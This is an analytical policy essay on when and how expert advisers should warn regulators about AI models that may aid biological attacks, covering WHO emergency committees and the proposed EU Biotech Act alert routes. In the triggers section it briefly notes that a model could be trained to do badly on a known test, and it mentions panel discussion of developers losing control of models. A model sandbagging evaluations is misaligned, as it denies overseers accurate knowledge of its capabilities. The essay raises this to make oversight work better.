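Independent evaluators have less reason than developers to judge a model favorably, but they often get less time with it, and even a careful evaluation may address a narrower question than the one members face. For example, the AI Security Institute's finding about plans for recreating a virus is about writing the plans, not carrying them out in a laboratory.

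Many biological models are public, so members can download and test them. They are hard to assess because there are so many and each improves only a little on the last. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* concludes from its spring 2026 survey of new tools that individual advances may seem incremental but their combined trajectory is significant. A group that reviews models one at a time could clear ten of them and miss what a skilled user could do by combining them.

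Incident reports show what people try to do with a model. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse, one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) wants to know what the AI could and could not help this person do. He complains that most readers of such a disclosure instead conclude either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards worked. Company logs seldom settle his question, because they record the conversation but not what happened in the laboratory.

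Members may learn from intelligence reports that a state or a terrorist group is looking for help. They then know how much is at stake, but little about the model. Secret reports are also awkward to use when only some members are allowed to read them.

Advisers can rarely compel anyone to show them this evidence. American advisory committees normally have no power to demand a company's documents, and WHO's advisers on the origins of COVID-19 never got the data they wanted from China. The AI Act Scientific Panel is better placed because it can ask the AI Office to use its powers to demand documents and test models. If a company refuses to share a result it must already have, members can reasonably treat the refusal as weak evidence of danger, because the company would benefit from sharing a reassuring result. The evidence is weak because the company may also be protecting trade secrets or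 keeping dangerous details from spreading.

### Suspicion and proof

Laws often let an authority act on "reasonable grounds to suspect" something, one of the lowest legal standards of evidence. In *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1970), a case about an arrest, the British judge Lord Devlin described suspicion as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". He placed it near the start of an investigation, with proof at the end. To be reasonable, the suspicion must rest on facts that an outsider could examine. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a stricter test. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require much more.

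The EU's AI Act sets a low bar for alerts. Its scientific panel may send a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. Members therefore have to say which model worries them, what it can do and what harm might follow, but they do not have to show that the harm is likely.

Suppose that in a small test with harmless materials, three of ten beginners using a new model complete a step at which beginners almost always fail. This is not proof, because the three could have been lucky. But unlike a rumour that the model is "scary good at virology", the result gives reasonable grounds to suspect that the model helps, and others can check it.

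Courts have mostly avoided assigning percentages to phrases like "reasonable suspicion". An advisory group has more reason to try, because a virologist and a machine-learning researcher may both use the phrase when one means a 1% chance and the other means 40%.

### A threshold based on costs

The right percentage depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let B be the harm that a justified early alert prevents, and C the cost of a false alarm. If the danger is real with probability p, an alert gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm when

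p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

If the benefit of a correct alert (B) is 50 and the harm of a false one (C) is 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A group that alerted only on models exactly at this threshold would be wrong 50 times out of 51 on average and would still break even, because the benefit of the one correct alert would equal the combined harm of the 50 false ones.

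The ratio of 50 to 1 is an illustration. A ratio of 10 to 1 would set the threshold at 9%, and 200 to 1 would set it at 0.5%. Scientists have no special authority to choose between these ratios, because the choice depends on how much delay and inconvenience people should accept to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. The regulator should set the ratio in advance and publish it, and the experts should estimate p. Otherwise each member will apply their own ratio, and votes that appear to be about virology will partly reflect members' political judgments.

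B also depends on how often the AI Office acts on justified alerts. If it acted on only one in five, the average benefit would fall from 50 to 10, and members should then require a 9% chance of danger before risking their credibility. An alert can prevent much less harm once an open biological model is in circulation, so the group should be readiest to warn about such a model just before its release, although it will usually know least then.

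C, the cost of a false alarm, includes the cost to the company and its users and the damage to the group's reputation. That damage probably grows with each false alarm, so the threshold for issuing an alert may need to rise as they accumulate.

The formula compares issuing an alert today with issuing none, but members can also wait. Waiting makes sense if a particular test could change their minds and the result will be available before the danger arrives. A group that postpones a decision should name the test and the date it expects the result, because a general need for "more evidence" can justify waiting indefinitely.

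### How many votes an alert should need

Even members who agree on the threshold will disagree about p, and a voting rule has to turn their opinions into one decision. Take a group of 25, the maximum size of the proposed Advisory Group on Biosecurity. Suppose that each member recognises a real danger with probability 0.6, mistakes a harmless model for a dangerous one with probability 0.2, and judges independently of the others. If q is the chance that one member votes for an alert, the chance of exactly i votes is

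(25 choose i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(25 − i),

where "25 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i members from 25. Adding up these chances from the required number of votes to 25 gives the probability of an alert. The last column below assumes that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and again sets B at 50 and C at 1.

| Votes needed | Real dangers caught | Harmless models flagged | Net benefit per 1,000 models |
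|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 58% | About 1,950 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 1.7% | About 2,450 |
| 13 (a majority) | 85% | 0.04% | About 2,115 |

A majority rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses 15% of the real dangers. Requiring only five votes catches nearly all of them but also flags more than half of the harmless models. In this example five votes does worse than a majority, even though a missed danger is counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. Ten votes does best, and the best number changes little with the share of dangerous models. It is nine if one model in ten is dangerous and 12 if one in a thousand is. On these assumptions, a simple majority, such as the 31 of 60 votes that the AI panel requires, is therefore slightly too strict.

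Requiring a majority is much too strict if members are less able to recognise real dangers. If each member recognised a real danger only 45% of the time, a majority of the 25 would catch just 31% of the dangers, fewer than one member chosen at random. Requiring ten votes would still catch 76%. On questions of virology, most members of the AI panel may well recognise less than half of the real dangers.

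The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. If all 25 members read the same misleading company report, they will all be misled. If they always vote the same way, the group performs like a single member, catching 60% of dangers and flagging 20% of harmless models whatever the voting rule. For n members whose votes have an average correlation of r, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent voters as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r). Even at a correlation of only 0.2, 25 members are equivalent to about four independent voters.

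Group pressure can also suppress doubts. If a famous virologist speaks first and sounds relaxed, others may drop doubts they would have put on paper. The group could reduce this by having each member write down a probability and the reasons for it before anyone speaks, and by sending members to different sources. One could examine the company's data while another repeats part of the test and a third talks to the evaluators. Members can then argue and vote, but the secretariat should keep the first estimates, because they show how much of the final agreement came from the evidence rather than the discussion.

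### How WHO's emergency committees have decided

The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on diseases that cross borders, let WHO's Director-General declare a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC), the organisation's formal alarm. A committee of outside experts advises on each case, but the Director-General decides. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response, but the treaty sets no numerical threshold for any of these criteria.

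The best-known late alarm was for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reports that WHO published the official notification on 23 March 2014 and that the committee first met on 6 August, 136 days later. By then four countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The committee met for ten hours over two afternoons and concluded that the outbreak met the conditions (WHO, 2014). Almost all of the delay came before anyone asked the experts, so a lower voting threshold would have made no difference. Giving members the right to call their own meeting might have helped.

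*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* also blames the criteria, arguing that they gave too much weight to case numbers and too little to whether a country needed outside help to investigate and control the outbreak, even though local health services were quickly overwhelmed. For an AI model, the equivalent of a case count would be the number of people who had already used it to cause harm. A developer may admit, as Anthropic did in September 2026, that it can no longer rule out meaningful help to a would-be attacker. Such an admission is an earlier sign and deserves more weight than its lack of hard numbers suggests.

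When the WHO emergency committee for COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its 15 members were almost equally divided on whether to declare an emergency, according to one of them (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). They knew of 557 confirmed cases in China and 17 deaths (WHO, 2020). They also knew that the virus was passing between people, and had a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, where anything above 1 means a growing outbreak. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee advised against it.

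The committee met again on 30 January. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) reported that China by then had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had a total of 83, with transmission between people in three of the 18. This time the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and the Director-General declared an emergency.

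Under a 2% rule, the evidence on 23 January was already more than enough to justify an alert. The treaty's wording also leaves room for an early alert, since it refers to "risk" and to a response that is "potentially" required. But some members seem to have wanted to see the spread itself. They had reason to be cautious, because a declaration can lead governments to restrict travel and trade, which punishes the country that reported the outbreak.

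The lost week probably mattered less than the six weeks that followed. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) cites a 2021 review which found that most countries stepped up their response substantially only after 11 March, when the Director-General called COVID-19 a pandemic. The word "pandemic" had no legal force under the Regulations. The formal alert had been in place since January, but governments had mostly not acted on it.

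The committees have also applied their criteria unevenly. Mullen and colleagues read all 66 statements the committees had issued up to early 2020, covering nine outbreaks. In 2016, one committee recommended declaring an emergency over the Zika virus without mentioning international spread or the need for a coordinated response. Another declined to recommend one for yellow fever that year, although it reported a risk of international spread and a need for more international support. In June 2019, the committee on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that the disease had reached Uganda and asked other countries to increase their funding. It still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria, then changed its mind a month later.

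*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* extends the analysis to 101 statements, up to November 2023. It finds that decisions were still inconsistent but were explained better. The average statement grew from about 1,000 words before COVID-19 to 3,000 afterwards, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss each criterion clearly. Both studies cover only published statements, so committee members may have reasoned more consistently in private. That would be of little help to a regulator, or to a company whose product was at stake, because they too would see only the published reasons.

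In the latest case, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency on 17 May 2026 over Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening a committee. There were only ten confirmed cases, eight in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and two in Uganda. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO assessed each of the three criteria and acknowledged significant uncertainty about the true number of infections. It considered the outbreak potentially much larger than the confirmed count, partly because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. The first version also reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which WHO withdrew the same day after another test came back negative. The rest of the reasoning did not depend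 on that case, so the declaration stood. The committee met two days later and agreed with it.

The early alarm did not stop the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, and names growing insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it. None of this shows that the alert was useless, since B is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the alert, which nobody can observe.

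An AI advisory group could copy the procedure. The chair and rapporteur would send a provisional alert when a dangerous model is days from release, and the full group would confirm or withdraw it within the week. This would suit open models particularly well.

### Graded alerts and minority opinions

In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee twice asked WHO to consider an intermediate level between an emergency and no emergency. In June 2024 governments instead adopted amendments that created a higher level of emergency, the "pandemic emergency", for infectious diseases only. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* reports that the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and that 11 of the treaty's 196 parties rejected them. WHO has since judged the 2026 Ebola epidemic to be an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

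An earlier draft included a lower level, the "early action alert", which would have carried only non-binding advice. Zhang and Guo think the negotiators were right to drop it. WHO already warns governments about smaller events through its outbreak bulletins and a dedicated information site, and another formal level could add bureaucracy. They also doubt that a weaker alert would have raised money, since even declaring a full emergency over mpox did not lead to vaccines being shared fairly among countries.

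This is convincing for outbreaks, where a lower level would have asked governments to pay attention without obliging anyone to act. It is less convincing for AI, because a regulator can respond to a weak warning with specific steps that impose little burden. If the burden of asking a company for its unpublished test results is only 0.1 on the earlier scale, and B is still 50, the threshold formula justifies the request at a 0.2% chance of danger. If the burden of suspending a popular model is 10, members should want a chance of about 17%. The real threshold for the request would be somewhat higher, since test results prevent harm only if somebody acts on them, but it would still be far below the threshold for suspension. An advisory group with a single kind of alert has to use the same threshold for both steps, and will probably choose one that is too high for the request and too low for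 the suspension.

Each alert level therefore needs its own action. One level might mean that the regulator asks for documents, the next that it orders independent tests, and the highest that it considers restricting the model. Without such actions, the levels may do harm, because a divided committee can settle on the middle one to avoid an argument, and people may treat anything below the top as reassurance, much as many governments waited for the word "pandemic" before acting.

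WHO also tailors its advice to its audience. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) rated the risk as very high for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere, and gave separate recommendations for each group of countries. An alert about an AI model could likewise recommend that the developer tighten the model's filters and that companies selling synthetic DNA check certain orders more carefully.

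Reporting minority opinions can partly substitute for an intermediate alert level. In January 2020 WHO announced that its committee held "divergent views", but did not say how many members had favoured an alarm or why. Governments heard that there was no emergency, although nearly half of the experts thought there was one. Under the assumptions of the voting example, seven votes out of 15 in favour would multiply the odds of a real danger by more than eight (a factor of 3 for each vote in favour and 0.5 for each vote against, or 3^7 × 0.5^8). The true figure must be far lower because all the members had heard the same briefings, but a near-even split was still a reason to prepare. An advisory group should send the regulator the vote count and the minority's reasons even when the vote for an alert fails.

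A decision-maker who has the advisers' reasons can act on them. In July 2022, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not recommended it, the first time a Director-General had overruled his advisers this way. The arguments on both sides were written down, and he took responsibility for choosing between them.

Dissent can also come from another institution. WHO ended the mpox emergency in 2023, but the disease kept spreading in Africa, and in August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention used its new power to declare a continental emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) notes that WHO declared another global emergency later that month, though it is unclear whether the African decision influenced it. Two bodies with separate powers are less likely than one to miss a danger, provided they don't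 simply rely on each other's assessments, but they will also raise more false alarms between them.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Much of the argument in January 2020 was about what the evidence had to show, and members had to settle that while the outbreak was growing. A group can instead agree beforehand which observation will make it act. WHO already does this for reports from countries. As *Global Public Health Security* explains, a government must report an event if at least two of four things are true: the event is serious, it is unusual, it risks spreading internationally, or it risks leading to travel or trade restrictions. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, the government must report even a single case.

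*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) found that the four questions caught about 96% of the events that mattered but correctly ruled out only 38% of the rest. That balance is sensible for a report, which takes a government little effort and lets WHO look more closely, but would be very poor for declaring emergencies.

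Panjabi, by contrast, describes a trigger that kept his team from escalating. In 2023, when he was the White House's top biosecurity official, he learned that H5N1 had infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi said no, because his team had already agreed to escalate only on signs of sustained transmission between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases, and kept watching.

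In October 2026 he proposed three triggers for AI and biology:

- someone without advanced biological training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement
- someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory
- proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work

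He deliberately excludes cases where an AI model only answers a dangerous question. All three triggers concern the step from information to physical work, where sceptics of AI-assisted weapons expect attackers to fail. An alert based on these triggers would therefore be hard to dismiss as a complaint about chatbots.

The triggers would need more work before a group could vote on them. "Substantially" and "advanced" are not defined numerically, and people could argue about whether existing studies have already met the first trigger. The third requires proof, which is a far higher standard than a 2% threshold would suggest, and the skill barrier would already have fallen by the time that proof arrived. Panjabi says he has paired each trigger with an action, but the actions are independent testing before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening of DNA orders. These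 mostly help people notice that a trigger has been met, so they have to be in place beforehand. He says much less about what a regulator should do afterward.

A usable trigger might read: "If at least three of ten beginners complete this harmless stand-in task with the model, and no more than one of ten does so without it, the advisory group meets within 72 hours and the regulator asks the developer to delay release until the group has voted." With so few participants, chance would sometimes produce this result. That is acceptable if the trigger leads only to a meeting and a short delay, but not if it takes a product off the market.

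Triggers have weaknesses that better wording will not fix. A developer who knows the test can train a model to do badly on it, so the group should keep some of the tasks secret and change them regularly. Nobody can write a trigger for a danger that nobody has imagined, and the slow accumulation that NTI describes might never set one off. The group should therefore have to meet and vote when a trigger is reached, but members should remain free to send an alert when none has been.

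## The proposed European route from biosecurity experts to the AI Office

The Advisory Group on Biosecurity does not exist yet. It would come from the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a draft regulation of 16 December 2025 that mostly aims to bring medicines and other health biotechnology to market faster. If the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt Article 52 as drafted, the group will have to warn officials whenever it has reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI model poses a biological systemic risk, meaning large-scale biological danger. The path of the warning depends on whether the EU's AI Act covers the model:

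- *The panel route.* If the AI Act covers the model, as it does a general-purpose chatbot, the group informs the AI Act Scientific Panel, which may then send a qualified alert to the AI Office.
- *The Commission route.* If the model is a biological one outside the AI Act, the group itself sends a qualified alert to the Commission and the member states.

The panel route leads to a regulator with strong powers, but neither the panel nor the regulator is required to act. On the Commission route, officials must act, but the draft gives them no new powers.

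### The group and its tasks

The Commission would appoint up to 25 "globally leading independent experts" in biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI. The AI Office should help set up the group, according to recital 104, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. Under Article 52, the group would have four tasks:

- follow advances in biotechnology and advise the Commission on new dangers, including on changes to the list of "biotechnology products of concern" and on audits of the companies that sell them
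- follow the capabilities and risks of AI models in biology throughout the models' life
- help prepare EU guidance and good practice for responsible work on such models
- help scientists, companies and security officials coordinate, and support international cooperation

Two of these tasks would require the group to keep watch, so unlike the NSABB, it would not have to wait for a question. It could also adopt opinions on anything within its mandate. On paper, this mandate is one of the better ones among biosecurity bodies.

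The group may find this route hard to use. Article 52 mentions no staff or budget, although there are hundreds of biological AI tools to follow. The group would also work under the Commission's general framework for expert groups. Under its standard rules, members can get a meeting called only if a majority ask for one and the responsible department agrees.

It is also unclear which models the group must watch. In Article 52, the phrase "AI models in biological applications" seems to cover any AI model used for biology, including a chatbot. In recital 102, the same phrase means only models that the AI Act does not cover. Under the narrower reading, the group would have to tell the panel about a dangerous chatbot but would have no duty to look for one. Courts give a law's articles priority over its recitals, so the broader reading should apply, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by changing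 a few words.

Before the Commission wrote its draft, companies wanted common EU rules for screening customers who order sensitive products such as synthetic DNA, because national rules differ. Parliament asked for biosecurity screening standards in a July 2025 resolution, which its industry committee had backed by 53 votes to 11, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs' blueprint to strengthen EU biotech and biomanufacturing sectors*. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff document explaining the reasoning behind the proposal, also cites two security studies. One was a joint risk assessment with member states, which found biosecurity risks that needed mitigation, and the other was a 2024 report in which Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, called for stronger defences against new biological threats, including synthetic pathogens. As the Commission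 describes them, none of these included a call for a standing group that could raise alerts about AI models, and it is unclear who first proposed one.

### Why the AI Act misses many biological models

The AI Act regulates AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, and general-purpose AI models. The AI Office can therefore do little about a biological AI model that is not part of a larger system unless the model counts as general-purpose. The Act's definition requires that a model show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

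In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that turn this definition into a rough test. A model probably counts if training it took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that only proposes protein sequences fails the second condition, however much computing power went into it. In one of the guidelines' examples, a weather model trained with 10^24 operations does not count because its range of tasks is too narrow. Training ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about the same number of operations.

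The Act also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. Many biological models start out as research projects, but a developer could hardly rely on the exemption after selling access to drug companies.

The AI Act's strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk of a catastrophe, apply only to general-purpose models that count as having systemic risk. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about ten times as many as were used to train the protein model ESM3. Training computation is a reasonable first guide to what a chatbot can do, but it is much less useful for biological models, because a small model trained on dangerous viruses could pose a greater risk than a large one trained on harmless proteins.

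The boundary is less clear than the guidelines suggest. The Commission can classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even when it falls below the computing threshold. One criterion is the type of data the model takes in and produces, and the AI Act gives biological sequences as an example. Lawmakers therefore seem to have expected some biological models to be general-purpose. Recital 103 of the Biotech Act describes models that are trained on large sets of biological sequences and that people can adapt to many tasks, which sounds much like generality.

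The developer and the AI Office could argue for months about whether the AI Act applies to such a model, and the Advisory Group would have to choose a route before they settled the question. If the group chose the Commission route and the AI Act turned out to apply, the developer could argue that the group had no right to issue the alert.

When a chatbot operates a protein-design tool for its user, the danger may come from using the two together, but the AI Act covers the chatbot and probably not the tool. The group's best course would be to use both routes at once, which Article 52 does not prevent, by sending an alert about the tool and a notice to the panel about the chatbot.

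### An alert on the Commission route

Suppose a small European company has built a protein-design model called Linnet and plans to let anyone download it. On day 0, the company publishes test results suggesting that Linnet can redesign a known toxin so that it probably still works but DNA suppliers' order-screening software no longer recognises it. The company says it will release the model on day 30.

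A member of the Advisory Group reads the results on day 3 and asks for a meeting, which takes place on day 17. If the group has reasonable grounds to suspect a biological systemic risk, it must issue a qualified alert, either by a decision of the group or on the initiative of at least half its members. With all 25 seats filled, at least half means 13 members, which is also a simple majority. The initiative option would still help if the group sought consensus, as the standard rules encourage, and a few members disagreed.

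Fourteen members support an alert about Linnet. The alert has to be short and reasoned, name a contact at the developer and state the facts behind it. The group sends it to the Commission and all 27 governments on day 18, twelve days before the release. The 18 days are a guess, probably an optimistic one, because the draft sets no deadline for the group.

Under Article 53(2), the Commission and the member states must then take "appropriate measures to ensure a proper control of risks". The draft does not name the department or authority responsible, set a time limit or list any measures. The Commission can use only the powers that EU law gives it, and Article 53 does not let it demand Linnet's full test results, order a delay or fine the company.

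So on day 19, a Commission official would probably call the company and ask it to wait. A responsible company might well agree, especially if the official could tell it something it did not know. If it refused, the release would go ahead on day 30, and within days there could be thousands of copies that nobody could recall.

National governments may have more power than the Commission. EU export rules, for example, let a member state require a licence for unlisted goods and software on grounds of public security, and making software available electronically to people outside the EU can count as an export. This power is largely untested against models that anyone can download. With 28 recipients, each may also leave the matter to another. The government of the country where the developer is based is the obvious one to act, and the law could say so. If Linnet came from California, as did the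 AI-written viral genomes described earlier, European governments would have little power over its developer.

A drafting error makes the duty to act less certain. Article 53(2) applies to a qualified alert "as referred to in Article 52(3), point (d)", but that point is about helping scientists, companies and security officials coordinate. The alert is in Article 52(4). A court would almost certainly correct for this, since Article 52(3) contains no alert, but a company resisting a government's order would have one more argument. Article 52(5) also miscites the AI Act once, as Regulation 2019/1689 instead of 2024/1689. EU lawyers normally catch such errors before a law is final.

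The same draft is much stricter with companies that sell synthetic DNA. They must check who their customers are and whether those customers have a legitimate need for sequences of concern, refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours. Each country must have inspectors who can visit companies and demand records, and governments may fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Linnet's developer has no specific duties under Articles 52 and 53, so an inspector would have nothing to enforce.

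The group might therefore do most good by focusing on the DNA suppliers. It can advise the Commission to extend the list of products of concern, which the Commission can change by a delegated act. This is a kind of secondary legislation that is much quicker than a new law, although Parliament and the Council usually have two months to object. Suppliers would then have to check orders for the new items. This would make Linnet's designs harder to turn into physical material, though it would not withdraw the model. It would work best if the new entry described what a protein does, because a list of known sequences would miss the kind of design that makes Linnet dangerous.

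Article 53(1) provides a slower remedy by requiring the Commission to monitor biological systemic risk and propose ways to reduce it. These can include stronger biodefence or new regulation of the models themselves. Such regulation would take years to negotiate, so it could help only with Linnet's successors.

### An alert on the panel route

In this hypothetical example, a large company has released Corvus, a general-purpose chatbot trained with more than 10^25 operations. An independent evaluator finds that beginners who use it complete a laboratory step they usually fail. Most of the dates below are guesses because the law sets a time limit for only one of the decisions.

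| Day | Event | Time limit in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends its results to the Advisory Group | None |
| 14 | The group informs the panel | None |
| 35 | The panel votes for a qualified alert and sends it to the AI Office | None |
| 49 | The AI Office decides to act and informs the member states' AI Board | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| 50 | The Commission asks the company for documents | None |
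| 71 | The company replies | The Commission sets one in its request |
| 120 | Outside experts finish testing Corvus | None |
| 140 | The Commission requires stronger safeguards | None |

The first official decision takes seven weeks, and the law sets a time limit for only the last two. The public can use Corvus throughout the 20 weeks before the Commission requires any change.

*From the group to the panel.* The group must inform the panel if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, but Article 52 sets no form, contents or deadline for this notice. The panel does not have to reply. A duty to reply in writing within two weeks would be easy to add, and the group would then know whether the panel was working on the case.

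Article 68 of the AI Act tasks the panel with alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks, and Article 90 gives two grounds for an alert. The first is that the panel suspects a concrete risk. This is the low threshold described earlier, and the panel would use it for Corvus. The second is that a model seems to meet the conditions for being classified as a systemic-risk model, which is useful for a smaller model that the Commission has not yet classified. An alert must include a contact for the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant.

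If a majority of its members vote for the alert, the panel sends it through a secure online interface. The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel requires this interface to let members correct, change or withdraw an alert, so the panel could send an alert based on the evidence it has and amend it as new test results come in.

The panel may want to see the company's own tests before it votes. To request them, the rapporteur leading the task needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 members) and must explain why the work is impossible without the tests. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the company had three weeks to answer, the request would add five weeks to the timeline.

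Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may have no way to request the company's data. Only a rapporteur can make that request, and officials don't have to appoint one.

Even when the data arrive, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them. The 2025 regulation predates the proposal for the biosecurity group, so it makes no exception for the experts who raised the concern, even though they might be the best people in Europe to judge the company's results. The simplest solution would be for the Commission to appoint a few people to both bodies and choose one of them as rapporteur, which Article 52 does not rule out.

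*The AI Office's decision.* Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must either start to use its powers or close the alert. The office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and it may treat the alert as incomplete until it has an answer, so a badly prepared alert could wait much longer than two weeks. The office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for a company's documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. That looks like an oversight, as closing an alert is the more serious decision.

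If the office goes ahead, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on what to do. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, then has three main powers under the AI Act:

- *To demand information (Article 91).* The company has to supply the technical documents that the Act requires it to keep and anything else that officials need to check whether it is following the rules.
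- *To test the model (Article 92).* Officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so. They can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including to its source code.
- *To require changes (Article 93).* If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. It can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

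Officials may talk to the company before they use any of these powers. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter, which might save several weeks for Corvus. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to fine AI model companies in this way since August 2026.

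The Commission can ask a company for documents or start an evaluation without an alert. The main legal effect of an alert is that officials, who might otherwise delay, must decide within two weeks whether to act.

### What the extra step does

The group, the panel and the AI Office must each pass the warning about Corvus on before anyone acts on it. If each body passes on four out of five justified warnings, independently of the others, about 51% get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the group could write directly to the AI Office, 64% would get through (0.8 × 0.8).

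But the panel would also stop more false alarms. If each body passes on one in five unjustified warnings, 0.8% of them get through with the panel and 4% without it. This advantage is important when an alert might lead to restrictions on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but less so when the first consequence is only a request for documents.

The numbers are invented. The panel's decision would also not be independent of the group's, because most panel members would have to take the virology on trust. If they deferred to the biosecurity experts, the extra step would add delay without providing a real check.

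The panel route also depends on what it means for the AI Act to "cover" a model. Article 52(5) applies to any AI model the Act covers, but the panel can issue alerts only about general-purpose models. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system contains a specialised biological model, and the AI Act regulates the system as high-risk. If regulating the system counts as covering the model, the group cannot alert the Commission about it, and the panel cannot alert the AI Office. Article 52(5) could avoid this by referring to "a general-purpose AI model" instead, with all other alerts going to the Commission.

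### The case for the design

The draft's defenders can fairly reply that without Articles 52 and 53, a warning about Linnet would have no official route. No EU expert body seems to have a specific duty to watch biological AI models. The draft would at least give someone that duty, and officials who received a written alert could not later deny having been warned.

Sending alerts to every member state also protects the experts from political pressure, because 27 governments and the Commission would find it much harder than a single department to close an inconvenient alert quietly. National police and intelligence services may also have information about the people who want the model.

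There is also a good argument for light regulation. Most biological AI models help scientists understand diseases or design medicines, many come from university laboratories with no lawyers, and the evidence that they make attacks easier is still thin. If the EU gave every such laboratory the same duties as a large AI company, some would stop publishing or move elsewhere. The Commission plans to monitor the models first and propose stricter rules if the group's advice supports them.

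For chatbots, it makes sense to keep one regulator and one formal alert. The company deals with only one authority, and the panel's AI specialists can check whether the evaluator tested the model properly. The panel is short of biologists, but it gets written advice from a group that should have plenty. Action on Corvus also doesn't depend on the group, because panel members can start an alert themselves and the AI Office can investigate without an alert.

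This defence is convincing for the panel route, provided that the panel has to answer the group, but less so for the Commission route. Waiting for evidence before regulating biological models is reasonable, but officials then need a way to get it. If the Commission could demand test results only from developers whose models were the subject of an alert, the vast majority of laboratories would never face a demand. A power to order a short delay before release would be more intrusive, but it may be the only measure that works for a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released.

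### What the panel has done so far

There is no public sign that the AI Act Scientific Panel has issued a qualified alert about any model since its appointment in June 2026. The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none. This is only weak evidence that no alert was issued, because the panel's publication and confidentiality rules allow it to send an alert, and the AI Office to close it, without public disclosure.

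At its special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor how models reason and behave, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The published list of subjects did not include biology.

Panel members later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the panel can influence the regulator without a formal alert. The panel may usually work this way, since talking to officials is quicker than holding a vote of 60 people. Informal contact would save time in responding to a biological danger as long as the officials agreed with the experts, but if they disagreed, only a formal alert would oblige them to decide by a certain date.

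### Where Parliament and the Council stand

In December 2025, the Commission proposed the regulation that contains Article 52 together with a directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of human organs. The directive has moved faster, but its progress does not settle anything about the Advisory Group. *GM microbes* (2026), by Save Our Seeds, a group that campaigns against looser rules on genetic modification, reported on 25 November that Parliament had adopted its position on the micro-organisms. Negotiations with the Council were due to begin on 7 December.

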